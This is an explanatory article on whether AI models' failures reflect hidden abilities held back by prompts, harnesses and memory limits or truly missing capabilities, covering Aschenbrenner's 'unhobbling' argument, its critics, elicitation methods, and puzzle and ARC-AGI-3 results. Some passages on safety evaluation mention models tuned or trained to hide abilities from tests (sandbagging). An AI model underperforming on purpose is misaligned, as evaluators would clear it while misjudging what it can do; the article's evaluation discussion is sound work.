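# Removable handicaps and missing capabilities in AI models

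## The claim that AI models are held back, and the sceptics' reply

An AI model may fail at a task even though it has the ability, because something in how people train or run it keeps the ability from showing, such as a badly worded prompt, a missing tool or a limit on how long it can work. Or it may lack the ability, in which case developers have to teach it or build it. Both cases end in a wrong answer, so they look the same from outside. Since 2024 forecasters and safety researchers have argued over which explanation covers most of large language models' failures. Those who think the models usually have the ability speak of "unhobbling". To hobble a horse is to tie its legs together so that it cannot run off, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, applied the word to AI models in June 2024.

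### How a language model is made and run

A large language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It is a neural network, made up of layers of simple, connected processing units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training adjusts the weights.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network and correct its weights where it predicts badly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but only continues the text it receives, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Post-training turns the base model into one that answers. Developers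 train it on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning) and then apply reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward depends on which answers people prefer. For mathematics and code, an automatic check can supply the reward.

After that, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, and only the input changes. The context window, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once, has to hold the instructions, any documents, the conversation so far and the model's earlier output.

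That output can include intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and the model can use each step in producing the next. Early chatbots went straight to an answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning steps answered "sugar cube", while a model with them tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each line and settled on the coffee bean.

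A tool is a program, such as a web browser or a command line, that the model can call by writing a request. The harness (often called a "scaffold") is the software around the model that carries out the request, puts the result into the context window and calls the model again. An agent is a model that works in such a loop towards a goal with little supervision.

Long jobs produce more text than the context window can hold. One remedy is compaction, which replaces the full history with a summary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that it is hard to tell in advance which details the later steps will need. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 also tended to finish its work too early as its window filled up, a habit that some people nicknamed "context anxiety". Anthropic found that compaction alone did not fix this, so its engineers had the harness, the software that runs the model, clear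 the window entirely and restart the model with a handover note. When they later put Claude Opus 4.5 into the same harness, it did not have the habit, and the resets were unnecessary.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, published a book-length manuscript, *Situational Awareness*, on 4 June 2024. Its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, argued that it was "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He used AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system that could fully do a job like his own.

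The chapter measures growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computing power that developers used for training was growing by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year. Better algorithms were contributing about as much again by reducing the computation needed for the same result. He expected the two together to add between three and six orders of magnitude in the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of five, or a factor of 100,000.

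Unhobbling was the third source of progress, and he admitted that it was the hardest to quantify. He claimed that pretraining gives models large raw abilities, but that they are "hobbled in all sorts of dumb ways" that keep people from using those abilities. Until recently, he pointed out, language models had to do mathematics the way a person would if forced to answer a hard problem with the first thing that came to mind. Chain-of-thought prompting let them use a scratchpad, and he estimated that on reasoning problems this was worth more than a tenfold increase in computing power.

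He had five other obstacles on his list of those already removed, at least in part:

- RLHF got base models to apply their abilities to the user's question. Human raters liked a small model with RLHF as much as one more than 100 times larger without it. (That is a measure of what people prefer, which is some way from a measure of ability.)
- Scaffolding let several model calls plan, propose and criticise. On SWE-bench, a set of real software engineering problems, GPT-4 solved about 2% by itself and 14–23% inside an agent called Devin.
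- Tools gave ChatGPT a web browser and a way to run code.
- Context windows grew from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to more than a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. With a dictionary and a grammar of Kalamang in its window, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, Gemini learned to translate into it.
- Further post-training raised GPT-4 from about 50% to 72% on MATH, a set of school competition problems.

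His most useful evidence compares the GPT-4 base model with two versions built on it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the base model scored 5% on a set of agent tasks, the version OpenAI released scored 20%, and a version with better post-training, tools and scaffolding scored nearly 40%. But post-training changes a model's weights, so this roughly eightfold rise does not by itself show how much of the improvement came from abilities the base model already had and how much from abilities it was taught later.

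Aschenbrenner argued that models in 2024 were still "incredibly hobbled". They had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer, mostly answered without thinking first, and could not work independently for a day or a week and return a finished result. He expected three changes to turn the chatbot into something like a remote colleague.

The first was what he called onboarding. He compared GPT-4 to a smart new employee five minutes after arriving, who has not read the company's documents or met the team. A very long context window might hold all that material and prepare the model for the work, as a first month does for a new employee.

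Another was longer thinking. GPT-4 could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens, which he equated with a few minutes of human thought at 100 tokens a minute. Millions of tokens would correspond to months. To estimate the gain, he used a result from the board game Hex, where about 1.2 orders of magnitude more computation during play could replace one order of magnitude in training. If a similar ratio held for language models, four more orders of magnitude of thinking would be equivalent to about three of pretraining, very roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He thought that "a small amount" of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach a model to notice its errors and plan.

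Computer access came last. Instead of a few separate tools, a model would get the same screen, applications and meetings as any remote worker.

Aschenbrenner allowed that the error bars were large, and that unhobbling might stop short and leave the world with "expert chatbots". He also conceded in a footnote that models have had little chance to learn to sustain reasoning over a month of work, because the internet holds hardly any records of someone's complete reasoning over that long. Unlocking the ability, he wrote, "will require a new kind of training". The main text treats long projects as a small step from abilities the model already has, but the need for new training makes that step look more like teaching the model a new ability.

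### The sceptics' reply

The footnote caught the eye of one early reader, who wrote on a discussion forum in 2024 that the gap between chatbot and agent looked stubbornly large. Context windows had already grown enormously, this reader observed, and it had helped less than expected: a programmer no longer had to move the relevant code next to the cursor, but the models remained unreliable and still lost track of what they were doing. Producing far more tokens would help only if something kept the model on course, and to ask for that was to restate the problem. Computer access would be worth little until the same problem was solved. (In December 2024, after OpenAI had shown its o3 reasoning model, the reader added that Aschenbrenner seemed to have been right about longer thinking.)

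Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, examined the proposed fixes one at a time. Internet access does not make a model better at judging which sources to trust, or stop it from inventing them. Chain of thought works only if the model picks the right sub-questions and answers each correctly, so it depends on the ability it is supposed to unlock. Kannegieter's main objection was that models hallucinate, producing false but plausible statements. A research agent that fabricates even occasionally, and then builds on its fabrications, soon has worthless results. Kannegieter counted one use of the word "hallucination" in Aschenbrenner's 165 pages. On this view, none of these obstacles is unsolvable in principle, but solving them would take new tools and more time.

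Another objection was that no observation could count against the claim. If GPT-4 is as able as a bright teenager except where it is hobbled, then any failure a critic raises can be explained as another hobble. This is a fair objection to the essay as it stands, but it no longer holds if someone can say in advance how to recognize a hobble and then check for it.

The sceptics' case comes down to four weaknesses:

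- Unreliability: a model that can do a task does not do it every time, and may give different answers to the same input. Developers have lowered the failure rates, but according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* they remain too high for many high-stakes uses.
- Poor performance on long tasks: a small early error can derail a project of many steps. On evidence from before December 2025, the same experts put independent work over several days among the things that most specialists agreed AI could not do.
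- Poor sample efficiency: models need far more examples than people do to learn something new. Aschenbrenner himself compared pretraining to skimming a mathematics textbook at great speed, where a student would stop, try the problems, fail and try again.
- No continual learning: because the weights stay fixed, a model does not get lastingly better at a job by doing it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called this a "huge huge problem" in 2025, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought it less difficult than it seems, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* recounts.

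Aschenbrenner and the sceptics agree on much of this list. His own examples of what hobbled models in 2024 include their lack of long-term memory and their inability to carry out week-long projects. He and the sceptics disagree about what it would take to fix these weaknesses.

### Why the answer matters

The two diagnoses lead to different forecasts. If the ability is already in the model, one inexpensive change can release it, and usefulness can jump in a way that trends in computing power would not have predicted. If the ability is missing, its arrival depends on research, which is hard to date. Kannegieter was concerned about what governments do based on such forecasts. A state that expects AGI in three years may feel justified in nationalising laboratories or shutting out foreign researchers, and has little time for safety work. Ten more years would make these desperate measures unnecessary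 and give the safety work time to mature.

Safety evaluators worry more about mistaking a hidden dangerous ability for a missing one than about the opposite error, because they could clear a model whose ability somebody else can unlock. METR (2024) therefore recommended measuring what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work on it. It noted that people may modify the model after the test if its developer publishes the weights, a thief steals them or an employee tampers with them. It added that even if the weights are secure, many users will try prompts and tools that no evaluator thought of, and that a developer could have tuned the model to fail the particular test while leaving most of the underlying ability intact.

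Elicitation is the effort to find a model's best performance. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, presents it as a guard against underestimating what models can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. In a 2024 report on improvements made after training, METR also suggested adding a safety margin to the measured result, since no evaluator can try everything.

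Continual learning would also make evaluation harder, because once it works, the model in use will no longer be the one evaluators tested. A model's safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so learning during deployment could overwrite that training, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*.

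A high test score also overstates what a model can do in practice if the questions were in its training data or cover only a narrow range of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the difference between test results and real-world performance the "evaluation gap". A forecaster who takes such scores as a measure of raw ability will blame removable handicaps for poor real-world performance when the model actually lacks the capability.

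### The order of the tests

It makes sense to start with the cheapest test and move to a more expensive one only when the cheaper has failed to settle the matter:

1. Decide what would count as a hidden ability and what as a missing one, before looking at any result.
2. Run the same model, with the same weights, under better conditions: a clearer prompt, more tools, a better harness, more attempts.
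3. Give the model a small amount of further training, and see whether it improves by more than so little training could have taught it.
4. If nothing has worked yet, look for indirect signs that the ability is there.

It makes sense to apply these steps to unreliability first, because a model that sometimes succeeds at a task is already capable of it. Long tasks come next, then sample efficiency, then continual learning, where the model's fixed weights may be the obstacle. A forecaster can begin to estimate when these weaknesses might be fixed only after diagnosing them.

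## What counts as a hidden ability and what counts as a missing one

### Competence and performance

Linguists faced a version of this question in the 1960s, when Noam Chomsky separated competence, which is what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, which is how the speaker uses it on a particular occasion. A native speaker of English who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Most people get lost in a sentence with several clauses nested inside one another, but they know the grammar and have only run out of working memory. Someone who speaks only English, by contrast, cannot follow a sentence of Mandarin because they lack the knowledge.

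Psychologists who study infants and animals distinguish hidden abilities from missing ones, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) urges people who compare machines with humans to do the same. Babies, for example, seem to expect objects to fall. When researchers put on a puppet show, babies stared longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. Yet babies drop their toys without seeming to care that they will fall, perhaps because they have poor control of their hands.

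Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers never speak English, but that could be because they have the wrong vocal tract for it. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among humans and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. Since signing doesn't require a vocal tract, his failure made it more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn grammar.

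Firestone found both hidden and missing abilities in image-recognition networks. People can see at a glance whether two shapes are the same. Nine networks of a type common at the time performed at or barely above chance on this task, although they easily learned to tell whether one shape enclosed another. Neither blurred vision nor a restricted choice of answers could explain the failure, so Firestone counted it as a deep difference from human vision.

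The other outcome is harder to interpret. Many networks answered "elephant" when shown a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture. After researchers retrained them on images whose texture didn't indicate the object, the networks relied on shape. Firestone took this to mean that the networks could have used shape all along but had never needed to. But the researchers had to build a whole new training set, and that much training can teach an ability as well as reveal one. Anyone who follows Firestone's advice with a language model therefore needs a limit on how much help to give.

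### What it means for a model to try

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) tried to define capability specifically for machine-learning models. They identify a language model with its architecture and weights. They treat everything else, including the prompt, the method of picking each next token and the software around the model, as "background conditions", like the lighting in a room where an expert examines a vase.

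One paper starts from a definition that it suggests most people in the field already use: a model can do a task if there are some background conditions under which it does the task reliably. But a model could meet this definition by getting the right answers by coincidence. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without adding anything. Similarly, an expert who seems to spot forged Ming vases may only have memorised the labels on the vases in the test.

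So Harding and Sharadin add a condition. A model has a capability if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". They do not mean that the model wants anything. It tries to add, in their sense, when adding is the best explanation of its output, and they propose a test for this that needs only the model's behaviour:

- Change something that matters to the task, and the output should change. If 23 becomes 24, the answer should no longer be 57.
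- Change something that does not matter, and the output should stay the same. "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should still get 57.

The model told to output 57 fails this test. An evaluator would decide on the test in advance, discard the outputs that were not attempts, and measure how often the rest were right.

Judging a model's abilities by what it can do when it tries works well for refusals. Harding and Sharadin argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback mostly preserves what a model can do when it tries but changes how often it tries, so a model that declines to write hate speech has usually kept the ability. They also use the idea to distinguish two kinds of prompt. A few solved examples show the model which task to attempt, while asking it to reason step by step makes an attempt more likely to succeed.

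The analysis has a problem if training works so well that the model never tries, whatever the prompt. It may still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried, yet most people would say it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition from earlier work on human abilities. The model must have some action practically available to it, meaning an output it is reasonably likely to produce, by which it would do the task. They also admit that their behavioural test is crude. In translation, for example, almost any change to the input changes the correct output, so there are almost no irrelevant changes to try.

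The notion of trying is of limited help in settling the dispute about unhobbling, because most of the failures that sceptics point to are failed attempts. An agent that loses track of a long project halfway through was trying to complete it. Whether the model had the capability in such cases depends on what counts as "some background conditions", and the definition sets no limit on those. When Gemini worked on Kalamang from the books in its context window, it was translating, so by this definition it had the capability. But its knowledge of the language came from those books, and a forecaster who wants to know what was already in the model has to take account of that.

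### A working definition

A budget supplies the limit. Let E(m, B) be the best score that model m reaches on a task under any intervention that costs at most B, where an intervention is any change made to get better performance, such as a new prompt, a tool or further training. E(m, 0) is then the default score, the one the model gets with no help. With τ (tau) as the score that counts as success, the working definition is:

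- The ability is latent, or hidden, at budget B if E(m, 0) < τ and E(m, B) ≥ τ.
- The ability is missing at budget B if E(m, B) < τ.

This is a convention, and it gives an answer only after the judge has declared the threshold τ, the budget B, and how much information about the task the intervention may supply. The information needs its own limit because the budget doesn't reliably limit it. A leaked answer sheet uses none of the budget but supplies every answer, while a ten-word prompt that engineers found after a month of searching may contain no facts about the task.

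*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to count the information. The paper aims to make precise the claim that a model learns almost everything in pretraining and that later training only brings it out. It measures the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a target score when given access to the model. A model is "(b, δ)-adaptable" to a task if a program of at most b bits is enough to reach the score δ. If the budget B is measured in bits and τ = δ, this is the same condition as E(m, B) ≥ τ.

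The program may contain a prompt, a set of training examples or a small set of extra weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compress the prompts and examples using the model's predictions. Text that is less probable under the model takes up more bits, so the program's length roughly measures how much the intervention adds to what the model has already learned.

On a set of school mathematics problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the score of the largest model, the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, to 72.2%. Half a kilobyte is too small to teach arithmetic and English from scratch, so nearly all of that ability must have been in the model already.

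Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the finished program, not the work that went into finding it. Anyone who cares how much money or computing power it takes to release an ability also has to limit those.

Nobody can try every intervention, either, so the best score a team finds is only a lower bound on E(m, B). One success is enough to show that an ability is latent, but a verdict of "missing" means only that nobody has found an intervention that works yet. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note the same limit in their own numbers, since a shorter program than the ones they found may exist.

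### Telling revealing from teaching

When a model improves after an intervention, the intervention may have revealed an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. To check, researchers can apply exactly the same intervention to a model thought to lack the ability. If that model also succeeds, the intervention can teach the task, and the first model's success is little evidence of what it knew before.

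As a control, Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran their methods on a copy of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with random weights, as it was before any training. Its best score on the mathematics problems was 1.1%, against 67.6% for the pretrained version, which shows that the ability came from pretraining and not from the interventions. But an untrained network cannot read the question, and it would fail almost any task after almost any small intervention. To test whether a model had one particular ability, the control should be able to read the task, follow instructions and learn from examples, and should lack only that ability. A smaller model from the same family may do, or an earlier version of the same model.

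A gain is easy to overinterpret without a control. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained some models to hide what they could do. They found that further training on a single correct example sometimes also raised the scores of models that were hiding nothing.

Even when the weaker model is well chosen, the stronger model may succeed where the weaker one fails only because it learns faster from the same examples. To check for this, the judge can give the stronger model the same number of examples of a task of similar difficulty with newly invented rules, which its training can't have covered. If it masters the new task just as quickly, fast learning would explain both results.

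### An invented example

Suppose an accountancy firm wants to know whether a strong model can check a page of bookkeeping and name the entry that is wrong. By default it usually fails. The judge declares the terms before running anything. Success means 80% of 1,000 test pages. The budget is one rewritten prompt and at most 50 worked examples, and nothing in either may come from the test pages. The control is a weaker model that can read the pages and follow instructions but has always been poor at the task. The scores, all invented, are these:

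| Intervention | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| None (default) | 22% | 8% |
| Prompt telling the model to check the entries one at a time | 61% | 10% |
| The same prompt, and training on 50 examples | 84% | 14% |
| The same prompt, and training on 50,000 examples | 93% | 86% |

The strong model nearly triples its score with a prompt that contains no bookkeeping, so it clearly had some of the ability already. But 61% is below the threshold, so the ability would have counted as missing if the budget had covered only a prompt. With a threshold of 60%, the same result would have made it latent. The judge has to set the threshold before the results come in, because otherwise each side can choose the one that suits it.

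With 50 examples, the strong model scores 84%. On 1,000 pages, the margin of error is about two points either way, so the score is above 80%. On 100 pages, the margin would be about seven points, which is too wide to be sure. The weak model gained only six points over its default score, so the 50 examples were not enough to teach the task to a model that lacked the ability. The judge can therefore provisionally call the ability latent in the strong model.

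The weak model also passes after 50,000 examples, so this much training teaches bookkeeping. The strong model's result at that point is therefore not evidence that it already had the ability. If the strong model had stayed at 30% after 50 examples and reached 93% only after 50,000, the right conclusion would have been that it lacked the ability at the declared budget and learned it later.

Either of two other results at 50 examples would have reversed the verdict. If the weak model had jumped to 81%, it would have learned the skill from the examples, perhaps because all the errors followed one simple pattern that any model could pick up. Or the strong model might have gone from 20% to 83% on a bookkeeping system invented the week before. It would then be a fast learner, and its 84% would not show that it already knew bookkeeping. That would still be good news for the firm, and it would count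 against the sceptics' complaint that models need too many examples.

### Whether the claim can fail

Critics complain that no failure can count as evidence against the idea of unhobbling. When a fix has worked, people say the ability was "hobbled", and when no fix has worked, they assume one will be found later.

The objection is right about how people have used the word. Aschenbrenner's list of past unhobblings groups changes that the definition above would separate. Chain-of-thought prompting fits the definition of a latent ability well, because a few words in a prompt bring out the ability without changing the weights. Longer context windows do not fit, because they required a different model. GPT-4's gain on competition mathematics may or may not fit, depending on how much further training it took and what that training contained.

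A claim with declared terms can be shown to be false. "This model can do the task, and at most 50 examples will show it" is false if the control does just as well, or if the model's successes disappear when someone changes the numbers in the questions. A failed search for those examples should lower a forecaster's confidence by an amount that can be calculated with simple arithmetic, but it does not refute the claim outright, because the right 50 may exist and not have been tried.

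Suppose the forecaster starts at even odds that the ability is there, and that a search like this one finds 80% of the abilities that are there. After a failed search, the chance that the ability is there falls from 50% to about 17%. If such searches find only 30% of the abilities, the chance falls only to about 41%. A half-hearted search that fails is therefore weak evidence that the ability is missing, and anyone reporting one should state how many prompts and how much training the team tried. Researchers can estimate the detection rate by running such searches on models with deliberately hidden abilities, since they know which abilities are there.

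No definition can stop someone from raising the budget after every failure, from 50 examples to 5,000 and then to a new round of reinforcement learning. But once the budget is public, everyone can see it rising. Someone who said a prompt would be enough, and now says the model needs months of further training, has conceded most of the sceptic's argument.

### Whether a difference of degree is a real one

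The other objection is that the distinction between hidden and missing is empty because the line depends on where someone sets the budget. There is indeed no natural place for the line. Harding and Sharadin see no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and training a new one that starts from its weights. For them, fine-tuning produces a different model, but if it takes very little computing power compared with the original training, that is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. They suggest measuring how hard an ability is to bring out by how much computing power it takes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found no principled cut-off. They don't choose one, and instead report how the score rises as the program gets longer.

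That curve is informative even without a cut-off. With the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, a program of half a kilobyte was enough to get 72.2% on the mathematics problems. Reaching 78.4% took about 150 kilobytes, some 275 times as much, and much longer programs brought no substantial improvement. So the ability to get 70% of these problems right counts as hidden under almost any reasonable cut-off for program length, while whether the ability to get 78% does depends on the cut-off. Nothing that was tried came close to 90%.

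SmolLM3, a smaller model, is a clearer case of a missing ability. Its pretrained version levelled off at 58.4%, and it needed a program of about six gigabytes to get there. After its developers post-trained it, it reached 82.8%. At a threshold of 80%, the ability looks missing from the pretrained model, and post-training seems to have supplied it. The post-training data included practice problems written for this test, which may explain part of the rise.

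It also helps to have a category between hidden and missing abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by a model's probability of solving them within a limit on computation. Tasks below a tiny lower cut-off are effectively impossible for the model, and tasks above a much higher cut-off are ones it can do reliably. The paper treats the tasks in between, which the model sometimes solves, as the frontier of the model's learning. The upper cut-off keeps lucky guesses from counting as ability, which matters whenever the budget allows many attempts. As Harding and Sharadin point out, even a program that picks words at random will eventually get the right answer.

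A judge can find out how much the choice of budget matters by judging again with different budgets. If the strong model in the bookkeeping example passes with any budget from 10 to 500 examples and the weak one always fails, the exact cut-off doesn't matter. If the verdict changes between 40 and 60 examples, the judge should report the case as borderline.

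## Testing the same model under better conditions

Once a judge has defined success, the easiest experiment is to keep the model's weights fixed and change the conditions it runs under. If the score rises, further training cannot be the reason. Either the model already had the ability or the new conditions supplied the answers. The judge can check for leaked answers by reading what went into the prompt and the harness.

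It makes sense to check the test itself first, because no change of conditions can rescue a question that has no answer. Extra attempts come last because they multiply the cost. Each fault tends to leave its own trace in the logs:

| Possible fault | How it shows itself | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the test | Every model fails the same items | Solve each item independently and drop the bad ones |
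| Token or time limits | Answers break off or come back empty, or runs end at the clock | Raise the limit, or score only what came before it |
| Reasoning effort | The score climbs with each higher setting | Include the highest setting |
| Missing tools | The model describes a correct method but slips when it works by hand | Let it write and run code |
| Memory handling | The model keeps working out things it had already established | Keep its reasoning, and summarise old material instead of deleting it |
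| Prompt | Small changes of wording move the score a lot | Try several wordings |
| Too few attempts | Right answers turn up now and then | Sample more answers and check them |

### Impossible puzzles and answers that do not fit

In June 2025 a group at Apple published results that critics blamed on errors in the test and on token limits. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, on puzzles that the researchers could enlarge one step at a time. Two of the puzzles caused most of the argument:

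- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

The models had up to 64,000 tokens for each answer, and a simulator checked every move. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and eventually dropped to zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, leaving most of their tokens unused. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning might face a fundamental barrier.

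Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. If the boat holds three people, six or more pairs can never all get across, yet the Apple group marked the models wrong for not solving these puzzles. In Blocks World, another of the puzzles, the prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than a solution of any length, although the simulator accepted both.

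In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They stood by their conclusion because the models mostly failed from three pairs on, although the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles. It solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four people. That solution takes almost 200 crossings, but they are repetitive, since one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over a pair at a time. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few routes lead to a solution. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty, even among solvable puzzles.

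Lawsen's other main complaint was that the longest solutions did not fit within the token limit. Writing down one move takes about 10 tokens, so 64,000 tokens hold about 6,400 moves. That is enough for 12 disks, which need 4,095 moves, but not for 13, which need 8,191. The revised Apple paper leaves out everything above 12 disks. However, eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, so the limit cannot explain a collapse there. Lawsen suggested that the models were stopping early by choice, and quoted an output from someone else's replication in which a model broke off to keep its answer short.

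The position of the first mistake helps to separate these explanations. A model that runs out of space, or stops to save it, writes correct moves until it stops. With eight disks, Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the length problem by asking for only a few moves at a time and starting each new prompt from the position already reached. Gemini 2.5 Pro still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working on the puzzle together did worse. They struggled from four disks on, and often moved back and forth without breaking a rule or finishing.

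Several models did succeed when Lawsen asked them for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, and that a teacher who sets integrals to be done by hand learns nothing from a student who uses software. They had also tried putting the algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, but the models still failed at about the same point.

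The two sides were measuring different abilities. The models could produce a correct solution by writing a program, so the ban on programs hid that ability. They could not carry out a few hundred varied steps in text without a mistake, even when given smaller portions, a second copy of the model or the algorithm itself, so that ability counts as missing at that budget. These conclusions apply to models from 2025. For a forecaster who wants to know what work a model can do, the ability to write the program usually matters more, since few jobs forbid using a computer.

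### ARC-AGI-3 and its first scores

Poor memory handling is harder to spot than a token limit, because the answers look complete but unintelligent. The best-documented case involves ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games designed to test how efficiently a player learns something new. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop started in 2024, built the games and describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

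Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and gets no instructions or stated goal. The player has to experiment to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols. There are 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models, and another 55 that the foundation keeps for its competition.

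The score rewards learning from few actions. If a typical successful human needs h actions to finish a level and the AI needs a, the AI scores (h/a)² on that level. An AI that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and thinking between actions doesn't lower the score. The foundation stops a run at five times the human number of actions, but this has little effect on the score because a level finished at that point would earn only 4%.

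When the benchmark came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The foundation compared this with people's ability to solve 100% of the games, but the two figures measure different things. The 100% means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score about 48% on the public games under the scoring rule used for the models.

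At first the ARC Prize Foundation refused to report official scores from harnesses that people had built for these games. It published a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human play, which is like copying from a leaked answer sheet. It had also hired researchers to build general harnesses while they could see only three games. With one of these harnesses, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game that the researchers had not seen. On another game it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. The foundation concluded that scores from such harnesses are weak evidence of progress, because the gains do not carry over to new games. But the researchers could not have built the solution to an unseen game into their harness, so Opus 4.6 must already have had much of the ability it needed to score 97.1%.

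ARC Prize also searched the logs for the causes of failure. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its staff wrote a winning strategy for each game and had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with it. This method finds the point where a run goes wrong, but it cannot easily distinguish a model that never had a good plan from one whose good plan the harness deleted.

Researchers at OpenAI found that deletion of the model's reasoning and history was a large part of the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones, spending a long time on every action and making little progress. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action, so the model had to reinterpret the game each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest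 part. OpenAI switched on two general settings from its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that compacts old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, in both ways and published both results. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features of the model's own developer, which for Astra means keeping the reasoning between actions and compacting long histories. Neither harness adds tools such as code execution. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on the semi-private games for each setting of reasoning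 effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
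| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

In the Standard harness, Astra's score rises from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. In the Provider Adapter, effort hardly affects the score. Astra scored 34 points higher with good memory and no reasoning effort than with poor memory and maximum effort. Someone who saw only the Standard scores might have concluded that Astra needed to think harder, when it mainly needed to retain its earlier reasoning.

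The one oddity is that Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so this may be chance. Alternatively, a model with no private reasoning may do its working in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

The better scores also cost less. On the cases that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter and was about 3.7 times as fast. The best run still cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

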